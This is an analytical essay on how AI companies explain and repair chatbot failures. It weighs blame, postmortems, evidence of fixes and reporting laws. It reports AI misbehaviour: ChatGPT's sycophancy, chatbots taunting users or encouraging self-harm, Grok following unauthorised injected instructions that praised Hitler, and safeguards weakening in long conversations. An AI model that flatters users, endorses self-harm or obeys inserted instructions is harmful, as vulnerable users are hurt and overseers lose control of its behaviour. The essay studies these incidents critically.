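| The model gave way under pressure | A firmer model, or a filter on dosage advice | A different kind of pressure works |
| The system prompt told the chatbot to respect the doctor's decision | A better instruction, and perhaps a new contractor | The model does not follow the instruction |
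| Nobody tested a customer who argued | A test with insistent customers before each launch | Managers launch despite a bad result |
| Managers switched off the transfer to a pharmacist to save staff time | The transfer restored, and a safety review before anyone removes a safeguard | Pharmacists have too little time to check properly |

During the trials, every dosage question went to a pharmacist, so the contractor's instruction telling the chatbot to respect doctors' decisions may have been harmless. It became dangerous when the chain's managers removed the pharmacist. An investigator who stopped at the instruction would probably conclude that the contractor had been careless, and might never ask whether anyone had told the contractor about the change.

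Where a search for causes stops could affect how many customers remain at risk. Suppose that 100 customers a month wrongly claim a doctor's approval for a higher dose, and the chatbot gives 30 of them dangerous advice. If a warning persuades a tenth of the customers to check first, about 27 still get dangerous advice. An instruction against sycophancy reduced unsafe agreement by about a quarter in the MedPRESS experiments, and the same reduction here would leave about 23. If all 100 questions went to pharmacists who missed two of the false claims, two customers would get dangerous advice. A test would change the number only if a bad result could stop the launch.

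These figures depend on pharmacists being careful, and restoring the transfer would also cost much more than adding a warning. An earlier cause is not always more useful. The chain might have wanted to save staff time because of low drug prices or competition from other pharmacies, which it cannot change. Making several of these repairs together would be sensible, since each one fails in a different way.

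### Does blame change what people learn?

Accident histories suggest that blame affects the search for causes, but they usually start with a disaster and work backwards. Researchers have also compared teams, hospitals and surgeons, mostly in medicine, where deaths and errors are easier to count.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Edmondson expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. Another researcher, who did not know the rates, then visited the units and found that staff discussed mistakes openly in some and feared punishment in others. The open units had recorded more errors, probably because they reported a larger share of their mistakes.

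The study covered only eight units and did not prove that openness later made patients safer, but it is still a good reason not to rank AI companies by how many failures they disclose. Chatbot testers may be even easier than nurses to discourage from reporting problems to their managers, because a nurse who gives the wrong drug usually knows it was an error, while a tester who thinks a chatbot "feels off" has less evidence to point to.

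Edmondson later asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. According to a passage quoted in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017), they typically answered 2% to 5%, but said their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Both ranges are the executives' guesses.

*Learning Through the Distribution of Failures Within an Organization* (Desai, 2015) is the most relevant study for companies that blame one employee. It followed over 115 Californian hospitals (CU Denver Business School, 2015) that performed heart bypass surgery from 2003 to 2010. Death rates improved most where the deaths were spread across many surgeons' patients. Where a few surgeons accounted for most of the deaths, surgeons tended to leave, but the hospital was less likely to change its procedures.

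Fortune (2015) reported that death rates at those hospitals did not fall even when the surgeons with poor results had left, which is hard to explain if those surgeons were the whole problem. Desai also described a hospital where half of the surgeons had lost at least one bypass patient in two years. It introduced new protocols, training and review committees, and no bypass patient died the next year, though a single good year could be partly luck.

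Desai could not assign deaths to surgeons at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the result. The mechanism should still apply fairly well to AI companies. After xAI blamed one employee for Grok's altered prompt, someone got another edit past its code review within three months.

Desai found better learning where responsibility was harder to pin on anyone. *My Bad!* (Myers, Staats and Gino, 2014) might seem to support the opposite conclusion. It proposed that people are more likely to attribute a failure to themselves when it is clear who was responsible, and that they then put more effort into learning. Field and laboratory data supported this.

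The two results are compatible because one concerns individuals and the other concerns organisations. A surgeon who accepts responsibility for a mistake has a reason to practise, but if the hospital treats that mistake as the full explanation, it has a reason to change nothing else. For a chatbot company, the best combination may be a team that clearly accepts responsibility for the failure and an investigation that also looks for causes outside that team. Applying Myers and colleagues' finding to a whole company is an analogy, however, since a company has no single view of its own failures.

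Other people's failures may be easier to learn from than one's own. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2012) followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures over ten years. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but they did learn from their colleagues' failures. People tend to blame circumstances for their own bad results, which would explain the difference.

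A later study by Lee and Park covered more than 300 surgeons at 133 Californian hospitals between 2003 and 2018. It found that surgeons did improve after their own failures, but that after a point more failures brought no further improvement. In a summary of the study, Carnegie Mellon University noted that the result may not apply in other settings.

Surgeons at one hospital can talk to each other and see the same patients' records, while AI companies mostly have to learn about each other's failures from public statements. Those statements can help, as Microsoft's remark about Bing reflecting users' tone might have helped xAI. Unlike a surgeon, an AI developer can replay the case that went wrong thousands of times. But it may replace the model within months, and lessons about the old model may no longer apply to the new one.

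Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) found that American airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had lower accident rates, although this applied mainly to specialised airlines. They suggested that varied causes lead to a deeper search than a simple explanation such as blaming the pilot does.

Many studies of learning from failure predict each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures, a method that can find learning where none exists. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates this by simulating 1,000 operations, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of what came before. Although no learning was possible, the method often found strong "learning from failure."

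This happens because the total of past failures changes only when a failure happens. Between one failure and the next, the data always show a run of successes that ends in a failure. The method therefore estimates that failure becomes more likely as successes accumulate, and offsets this by estimating that each past failure makes another less likely. Running totals also break the usual test for statistical significance, which should give a false alarm 5% of the time but did so about half the time with these data.

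When the researchers analyzed data on real liver transplants with a better method, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure. In some versions of the analysis, one failure even made another more likely.

The paper lists the airline and heart surgeon studies among those that used similar methods. This bias makes failures look more instructive than they are, so it does not easily explain why surgeons seemed to learn so little from their own failures. It is a better reason to doubt studies that report large benefits from past failures. Desai's comparison depends on both the number of failures and their distribution, so it is unclear how much the criticism affects it.

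The evidence that blame changes what people report and which repairs they consider is stronger than the evidence that it changes the number of later failures. The effect on later failures is hard to establish partly because of delay. The Systems Thinker's *Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance* points out that the benefits of learning may arrive too late for anyone to connect them with the learning. None of the studies cited here examined an AI company.

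### Blameless postmortems and just culture

Some software companies try to keep blame out of their investigations by holding blameless postmortems. The engineers involved in a failure describe what they saw, what they expected and why their actions seemed reasonable. The team writes a timeline, lists the contributing conditions and gives each repair an owner and a deadline. The company doesn't punish anyone for an honest account. John Allspaw promoted the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google described its own version in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016).

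The practical argument against blame is that engineers who expect punishment will withhold some of what they know, and the investigation will miss it. The MIT notes on Comair add that listing what people should have done does not explain what they did.

A just culture keeps most of this protection but excludes reckless or malicious conduct. Reason (1997) rejects a complete ban on blame and recommends a substitution test, in which the investigator asks whether a similar person with the same training and information might have made the same error. If so, punishing the individual will achieve little, because a replacement would probably repeat it.

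The main objection is that both practices can protect the people with the most power. The practices began as a way to protect pilots, nurses and engineers from managers who wanted someone to punish. But managers who write a blameless account of their own decisions can say that "we" launched the product and "the process" missed the warning, without explaining why the launch date mattered more than the warning.

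The substitution test has the same weakness. At the pharmacy chain, another manager with the same budget might also have switched off the transfer to a pharmacist. If every chain cuts costs this way, every manager who does so is excused under the test. The test works best for people who could not change the conditions they worked under, and a senior manager often could.

A postmortem can record what senior managers knew and which alternatives they rejected, and leave it to someone else, such as the board or a regulator, to decide whether they should face consequences. The MIT notes similarly leave blame to the courts. But many lawsuits settle before a court decides who was at fault. If the postmortem also leaves out the managers' decisions, they may never have to answer for them.

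Companies can also be selective about whom they spare from blame. In its postmortem on sycophancy, OpenAI described its staff's mistakes without accusing any individual, but in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, it accused Adam Raine of misusing ChatGPT. Serious investigators would treat a user's behaviour as they treat an engineer's, and ask why it made sense at the time.

### Blaming users in public and fixing the flaw in private

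A company's public explanation may have no effect on its engineers. Its lawyers and press officers can blame the user while a technical team finds the real weakness and repairs it. If this is what usually happens, blaming users publicly may be unfair and mislead outsiders, but it does not stop the company from learning.

A company that publicly blames users may still investigate and address problems in its own product. Microsoft blamed Copilot's cruel replies on crafted prompts and strengthened its filters at the same time. OpenAI introduced parental controls two months before it told a court that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT. Liability law also gives companies a reason to say less than they know, so a company could make a misleading public statement even if its internal investigation was excellent.

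A company's public explanation and its internal search for causes are probably not completely separate. An engineer who writes that a filter was defective, after the chief executive has blamed hackers, creates a document that could be used in court to contradict the company. A manager who believes the public explanation may not pay for a longer search. James Reason suggests that familiar responses such as "blame and train" survive because they relieve anxiety and show that somebody is acting, even if they prevent no accidents. A company can therefore come to believe a wrong explanation without intending to deceive anyone. After the Windsor incident, McDonnell Douglas made a repair that matched its public explanation but left the design flaw in place.

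Research on annual results weakly supports the idea that public explanations reflect something real inside a company. The magazine CFO described a study by Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens of company statements from 1975 to 1995. It found that firms that blamed poor results on specific internal causes they could control had better stock performance the following year. The admissions may not have caused the improvement, because managers may be more willing to admit a problem once they know how to fix it. The study also concerned poor earnings, which are very different from a death that may lead to a lawsuit.

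What a company learns privately also does little to help others. In five studies with 1,238 participants, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020) found that people tended to keep their failures to themselves even when the information would have been useful to others. Companies have legal and commercial reasons to be even more secretive. If Microsoft discovered why Copilot taunted people but kept the cause private, another developer whose chatbot had the same weakness would have to find the cause independently.

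The wording of a public statement can't show which companies investigated properly. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of companies that found the deeper cause would blame the user in court, and so would 95% of those that never looked. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should put the chance that the company never looked at only about 51% after reading the filing. Other evidence would be much more informative:

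- An internal investigation from the days after the incident, especially one that considers causes the company did not mention in public.
- A new release test based on the failed conversation, with the authority to block a launch.
- A change in staffing, budgets or approval rules, if the investigation found that these had contributed.
- Repair records that show what engineers changed and when.

Most of this is confidential, but outsiders can test how general a repair is. They could write a few hundred variations of the prompt that caused the incident, including plain questions that someone with no wish to trick the chatbot might ask, and compare how the old and new versions of the system respond. If only close copies of the original prompt get safer answers, the company has probably treated the incident as an attack and blocked that prompt. If the plain questions also get safer answers, the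 company may have found the underlying weakness.

Even that result could mislead, because a new model might do better for unrelated reasons. To rule those out, testers would need the old version, ideally with each change applied separately, but companies often withdraw old models. A stronger study would compare many similar incidents to test whether the same failure returned more often after companies blamed users than after they blamed their own decisions. It would have to control for the severity of the harm and the threat of a lawsuit, since both affect what a company says and how hard it looks for the cause.

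## Do the underlying design flaws get fixed?

When a company explains an incident, it usually also announces a repair, and outsiders can sometimes check the repair even if they can't check the explanation. The table covers the incidents described so far. Its last column lists only later cases from among these incidents, so "none here" doesn't mean the failure never came back.

| Incident | Stated cause | Announced repair | Evidence of the repair | Next similar incident |
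|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | A coordinated attack and an oversight | Shutdown | Tay went offline | Bing Chat, 2023 |
| Air Canada, 2022 | The chatbot, and a customer who did not check | An update to the chatbot | An employee's email | None here |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Long sessions, and a model that reflected the user's tone | A limit of five questions per session | Users could see the limit | Copilot, 2024 |
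| Tessa, 2023 | A vendor's upgrade | Withdrawal | Tessa went offline | None here |
| DPD, January 2024 | A system update | AI part of the chat disabled | Company statement | None here |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Tuning without exceptions | Feature switched off, with testing before its return | The feature went offline | None here |
| Copilot, February 2024 | Crafted prompts | Stronger filters | Company statement | None here |
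| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Scarce sources, satire and odd searches | More than a dozen changes | Company statement | None here |
| Grok, February 2025 | One employee | Prompt line removed | Users could read the prompt | Grok, May 2025 |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised edit | Published prompts and stricter review | The prompts appeared; the review stayed private | Grok, July 2025 |
| ChatGPT flattery, April 2025 | Too much weight on user feedback, and no test for sycophancy | Return to an older version, new tests, a new launch rule | Users got the older version; OpenAI reported new tests | The older version was also too flattering |
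| Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | First weak safeguards in long chats, then misuse | Better safeguards and parental controls | The controls exist; OpenAI published test scores | Alleged in later lawsuits |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions that an update reactivated | Old code removed and the system reorganised | A newly published prompt | Absurd praise for Musk, autumn 2025 |
| Grok images, January 2026 | Users' requests | Limits on who could edit images, then on what they could make | Company announcements | None here |

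Withdrawals are the easiest repairs to confirm, because anyone could see that Tay and Tessa had been taken offline. They are also the least informative, because a chatbot that is switched off cannot fail again, whatever was wrong with it.

### Patches and design changes

A patch stops a known failure from recurring in roughly the same form. Filters, deleted prompt lines and limits on conversation length are patches. A design change alters the conditions that produced the failure, such as the signals used in training, the rules for approving a launch, or who may use the product.

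Patches are fast. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt within hours of deciding that the April update was too flattering, while a newly trained default model took until August. A company that waited to find the deeper cause before patching anything would leave its users at risk.

Problems arise when the company stops there. Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier example adds a filter that blocks the phrase "double dose". If the next customer asks about taking two tablets instead of one, the filter lets the question through. The wording matters much less if the chain goes back to sending every dosage question to a pharmacist.

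The boundary between a patch and a design change is not always clear. Barring teenagers from a chatbot leaves the model unchanged, but it counts here as a design change because it protects them from failures that nobody has seen yet, which a filter for known phrases cannot do.

### Microsoft, from Tay to Copilot

Microsoft did not repeat Tay's most unusual flaw, which was that it learned from strangers as they talked to it. Bing Chat's bad replies arose within single conversations, and one user's abuse did not train it to insult the next. But Microsoft did repeat the broader mistake of releasing a chatbot to the public before finding out how it would respond to people who provoked it or simply kept talking.

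Copilot is a closer comparison, since it was Bing Chat under a new name. Microsoft had limited Bing's conversations to five questions, which gave the model less time to pick up a hostile user's tone. A year later, Copilot taunted a user who had asked about suicide. According to Hypertext, that conversation was also long, so Microsoft had presumably dropped the limit by then. Limits like this are hard to keep because they also interrupt people doing long, harmless tasks.

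This may have been the same failure, with the model again reflecting the user's tone, or something quite different may have gone wrong. Microsoft's statement about crafted prompts was too vague to show which.

The Bing episode also started a discussion at OpenAI, which had supplied the underlying technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff talked about how "misaligned models", which behave in ways their developers don't intend, might manipulate people. Two years later OpenAI still released its flattering update without a test for sycophancy. Evidently, a company's staff can discuss a risk long before it affects what the company checks at launch.

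### Grok's published prompts

Publishing Grok's prompts, one of the repairs xAI promised in May 2025, was a real improvement because it let outsiders see the "politically incorrect" instruction that xAI added in July.

Publishing or reviewing Grok's main prompt could not have exposed the old lines that xAI later blamed for the chatbot's praise of Hitler, because those lines reached the model through other software. A stronger repair would check the complete text that the model receives, after every program has added its part. Engineers could run the release tests on that text and block any update that introduces an unapproved instruction. This would also catch an old line that an update brings back by accident.

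xAI then announced a second set of repairs. It had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Refactoring means reorganising software, usually without changing what it does. xAI did not explain which part of the new arrangement would stop a similar failure. It published the new prompt, but that could not settle the matter, since the July failure came from text outside the published prompt.

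The three Grok failures from February to July look like one organisational problem, in which instructions reached the public version of Grok without an effective check. xAI's repairs closely matched its explanations of what had gone wrong. Each repair made sense for the incident that had just happened but left open the route by which the next bad instruction reached Grok.

Unlike the earlier incidents, the sexualised images of January 2026 came from a working feature that did what users asked, with no stray instruction involved. The release decision was similar, because xAI already had notice that its tools could undress real people. Its restrictions on image editing were closer to a design change than anything it did in 2025, because they limited what the product would do for every user.

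California opened an investigation on January 14 into the spread of "nonconsensual sexually explicit material," according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The opening of an investigation doesn't show whether X's restrictions worked. An investigator could test them by submitting the same photographs and requests before and after each change, from both free and paid accounts.

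### OpenAI's launch rule and the model it kept

In its May 2025 postmortem, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even if user tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The launch rule was a design change that addressed the cause OpenAI had admitted, which was letting good metrics outweigh its testers' unease.

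The rule applied to new launches, but the public was already using a flawed model. The version OpenAI restored in April was also too flattering, and it stayed in use until GPT-5 replaced it in August. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, partly because they preferred its "conversational style and warmth" (OpenAI, 2026). It is not clear that bringing back an old model counts as a launch, so the rule may not have applied.

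OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the personality options people had missed. The announcement did not mention sycophancy. Silberling (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models and was at the centre of several lawsuits.

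Low use may well have been the real reason OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. But low use is a poor measure of risk, because the people still using GPT-4o probably included those most attached to it. OpenAI also kept the model available to outside developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so other companies could keep building chatbots with it.

Commercial pressure also worked against the repair. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. User growth need not come from flattery, but returning users had also been one of the measures that favoured the April update, so a rule about blocking launches would matter most under this kind of pressure.

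### How good is the evidence that ChatGPT improved?

In July 2025, the Georgetown Law brief noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI published much more evidence that October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had revised GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians and tested it on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty.

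Software graded the replies in over 1,000 conversations of each kind. Clinicians separately compared the new model with GPT-4o on smaller sets. The fourth column below is derived from the second and third.

| Kind of conversation | Acceptable replies, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, revised GPT-5 | Fall in unacceptable replies | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
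| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement in every category. This is odd because they compared the revised model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the first GPT-5, so the improvement should have been larger. The two evaluations used different conversations, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, which could have raised the automated scores more than it improved the replies. The clinicians' ratings are also uncertain, since the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

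Even a fall of 39% is substantial, and outside researchers also found improvement. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, and researchers at MIT found it much better in simulated crises. The MIT group thought it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

The October report also shows a gap in the May promise. OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. These were not standard tests when GPT-5 launched in August, three months after the company promised to let behaviour block a launch. The low score of 27% comes from difficult conversations and is weak evidence about ordinary ones. But it suggests that a launch rule depends heavily on the tests behind it, because managers cannot block a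 model for a problem that nobody has measured or noticed.

### Long conversations and parental controls

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) made the other major admission, that safeguards weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. The software that blocks dangerous content also sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were.

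Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory that tested GPT-5, told the Times that the chatbot could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

Both could be right. A model may refuse to describe a suicide method at the hundredth message mainly by keeping to a rule, but noticing that a hundred mild messages add up to a crisis is harder. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI later found that summaries of earlier safety concerns improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, though it still called recognizing such gradual risks a "difficult, long-term challenge".

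This work followed the technical explanation OpenAI gave in August. In November, OpenAI argued in court that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT. That argument would have led to different repairs, perhaps stricter terms or more account bans.

Parental controls had less to do with either explanation. OpenAI announced them in the August post. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised them within a month, and it released them in September. By January 2026 the company had also introduced software in most markets to predict whether a user was under 18. These were design changes because they affected who could use ChatGPT and on what terms.

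### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Florida had sued in June. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it.

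The states mainly argue that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to make them dependent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also allege that the company did too little safety testing between releases. If that is true, the launch rule of May 2025 did not work.

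OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" but conceded that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also told reporters that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is reassuring about most teenagers but not about the heaviest users. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT researchers, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already unhappy may have used ChatGPT more.

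The lawsuits alone are not enough to conclude that OpenAI's repairs failed. No court has yet tested their allegations. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the eight suits are not independent. A suit filed in late 2026 may also concern conversations from early 2025, before most of the repairs. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed several private suits the same day, describes the coordinated California litigation as dealing with the design and release of GPT-4o. To show that a flaw remained after the repairs, a plaintiff would need the date of each conversation and the version of the model.

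Growth in users also complicates the comparison. OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, and by February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, about 1.8 times as many. If harmful replies per user fell by 65%, the reduction OpenAI estimated for conversations about suicide, the total would fall by 37%, because 0.35 × 1.8 = 0.63. If they fell by 39%, the lowest figure from the clinicians, the total would rise by about 10%. ChatGPT could therefore become considerably safer for each user while lawyers saw more injured clients.

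The states may still obtain internal records that show whether the underlying design flaws get fixed. Documents showing that OpenAI delayed a model over its personality, or that managers overruled such a delay, would be better evidence than the company's promise to delay models for that reason.

### Character.AI and Sewell Setzer

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters based on fictional or real figures. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 in February 2024, after months of conversations with its chatbots. Some of the conversations were sexual, with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

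The company's defence fits none of the four categories of blame. In a motion quoted by Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, the company argued that the lawsuit would "impose liability for expressive content" and violate the right of millions of users to receive protected speech. In a later brief, quoted by the National Constitution Center, it argued that the First Amendment protects people listening to speech "regardless of its source".

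If the company's free-speech defence had succeeded, it could have ended much of the case without anyone establishing why the chatbot replied as it did. The case continued after Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", as the Free Speech Center reported.

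In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate committee that her lawyers had reviewed what her son wrote in his last minutes, but that she was not allowed to see it because the company claimed the messages as trade secrets. This is one party's account of a confidentiality dispute, but it shows how far a legal defence can limit what people outside a company learn, even when the person asking is the victim's mother.

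Character.AI changed its product anyway. On the day Garcia sued, it introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that a chatbot based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child. If her account gave her real age, the measures may not have applied, but in that case a child who lied about their birth date could have had the same conversation. The Welsh government warned in a guide on Hwb, its education site, that users could easily enter a fake age.

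On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced a larger change. It would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, first limiting them to two hours a day and then lowering the limit as the date approached. It also introduced age checks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as in force from November 25, but that doesn't show that it keeps every teenager out.

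*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, who called the ban a "good first step." Jain objected that the company had not explained how it would check ages or what would happen to teenagers who suddenly lost a chatbot they depended on. She added that adults still had the features that create such dependence. The ban therefore changed the design mainly for teenagers.

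In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms were not public, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). A settlement spares a family years of litigation, but it also means that no jury will decide what part the chatbot played in Sewell's death.

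### Do repairs follow the explanation or the pressure?

Character.AI argued in its defence that its chatbots' replies were protected speech, which by itself gave it no reason to keep teenagers away from them. When the company announced its fix, a ban on teenagers using the chatbots, it instead cited news reports and questions from regulators, in a statement quoted by Boyle. The Federal Trade Commission was then examining seven companies' chatbots and their effects on children.

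Companies that blamed users also made repairs, as Microsoft did with Copilot. X restricted Grok's image tools even for people who had done nothing wrong. If users were the only cause, warnings and bans would have been enough.

When companies blamed their software or their own decisions, the repair usually addressed the cause they named. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company may choose its explanation after it knows what it can fix.

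Pressure often explains the timing of fixes better. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had planned to say more about mental health after its next major update, but "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so at once. Nolan reported on January 9, 2026, that Musk had restricted Grok's image tools. California opened its investigation five days later, so publicity was probably enough to prompt that first step. Users were also mocking OpenAI's flattering update within days, and the company withdrew it without a lawsuit forcing it to.

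Pressure also seems to influence whom a fix protects. The most prominent lawsuits concerned children, and the most visible design changes were parental controls, a ban on open-ended chat for minors and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. New tests and better model training covered adults too, but OpenAI also offered them friendlier chatbot personalities and planned to allow erotic conversations. Some of the loudest public pressure came from adults who wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for several months.

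But changes announced a day after a lawsuit cannot be entirely a response to it, since engineers need longer than that to make them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was developing tests for sycophancy before the April update. The company also said its work on emotional distress was under way before the Raine family sued. Lawsuits and headlines may have sped up repairs that were already coming, or only led companies to announce them sooner.

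A few chosen cases cannot distinguish between these possibilities. All of them became famous, so every company faced some pressure, and there is no comparable group that faced none. Severe harm also both brings lawsuits and gives engineers a better reason to act. The cases leave out little-noticed failures that companies repaired quietly, because the press never reports those repairs.

The table at the start shows no pattern by type of blame. Among the incidents that companies blamed mainly on users, the failure returned or continued after Tay but not after Copilot. The same split appears between Bing Chat and DPD (blamed on software), Grok in May 2025 and Tessa (employees and vendors), and ChatGPT's flattery and Gemini's images (the company's own decisions). The failures that returned or continued all involved chatbots from Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI, which kept running general-purpose chatbots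 under close press attention. NEDA withdrew Tessa and DPD disabled its AI, so neither chatbot had much opportunity to fail again.

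## Which reporting rules would produce better explanations?

Most companies can choose whether to explain a chatbot's failure, and few explain it in any detail. Richards and colleagues found tagged responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added to the AI Incident Database since its editors began looking for them. Aviation, which inspired the database, relies much less on companies choosing to explain. It combines mandatory reports, confidential reports that give the reporter limited immunity, and investigations by an independent body.

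### How aviation obtains explanations

American airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. This duty applies regardless of who was at fault, so an airline can't avoid reporting a fire by blaming a passenger for it.

Mandatory reports do less to encourage candour. If the agency that receives a report can also punish the airline, a careful airline will describe the event fully but say little about its own mistakes.

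Confidential reporting in the United States grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA finds out about a violation some other way, it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within 10 days, as long as the violation was accidental, involved no crime or accident,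 and was the pilot's first in five years.

A pilot therefore has more to gain by describing a mistake than by blaming the controller. The scheme would work less well for a chatbot company, which often fears a lawsuit most, because a regulator can't waive a victim's claim for damages. It would work better for the company's staff. The OpenAI testers who thought the April 2025 update "felt" off could have told an outside body, which might have heard the same from testers elsewhere.

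The NTSB weakens the incentive to shift blame in a different way. The Board decides the probable cause of an accident, but it cannot fine anyone or write safety rules. Federal law keeps its report out of lawsuits for damages, though courts can still use its investigators' factual reports. Airlines and manufacturers help gather evidence because they know the aircraft, but they may not send lawyers to represent them. A manufacturer can still blame the pilot, but it has to convince engineers who have examined the wreckage, and winning that argument doesn't directly reduce what it owes in damages.

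The separation is incomplete, because a jury can still hear damaging facts. Good investigators also can't force a manufacturer to act. McDonnell Douglas, for example, did not redesign the DC-10's cargo door after it first failed.

A chatbot company may never find out that a user went to hospital after a conversation. Airlines seldom have this problem, because people notice a plane crash. A duty to report helps only if families, doctors or coroners have an easy way to tell the company or the regulator what happened.

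### One case under the current laws

Suppose an adult spends several weeks confiding in a popular general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot begins to encourage self-harm, and the user is badly hurt but survives. The family tells the company, which believes the user disguised the purpose of some messages. Several AI laws contain reporting duties that might seem to apply.

| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | Does it cover this case? | What must the company report about causes? |
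|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Depends on rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Usually not | It must investigate after reporting |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | In force | Probably, if the company built such a model | "Relevant information", which a voluntary code expands into a root-cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Almost certainly not | A short description of the incident |
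| California's SB 243 | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 | Yes | Nothing about individual incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Almost certainly not | Much the same as SB 53 |

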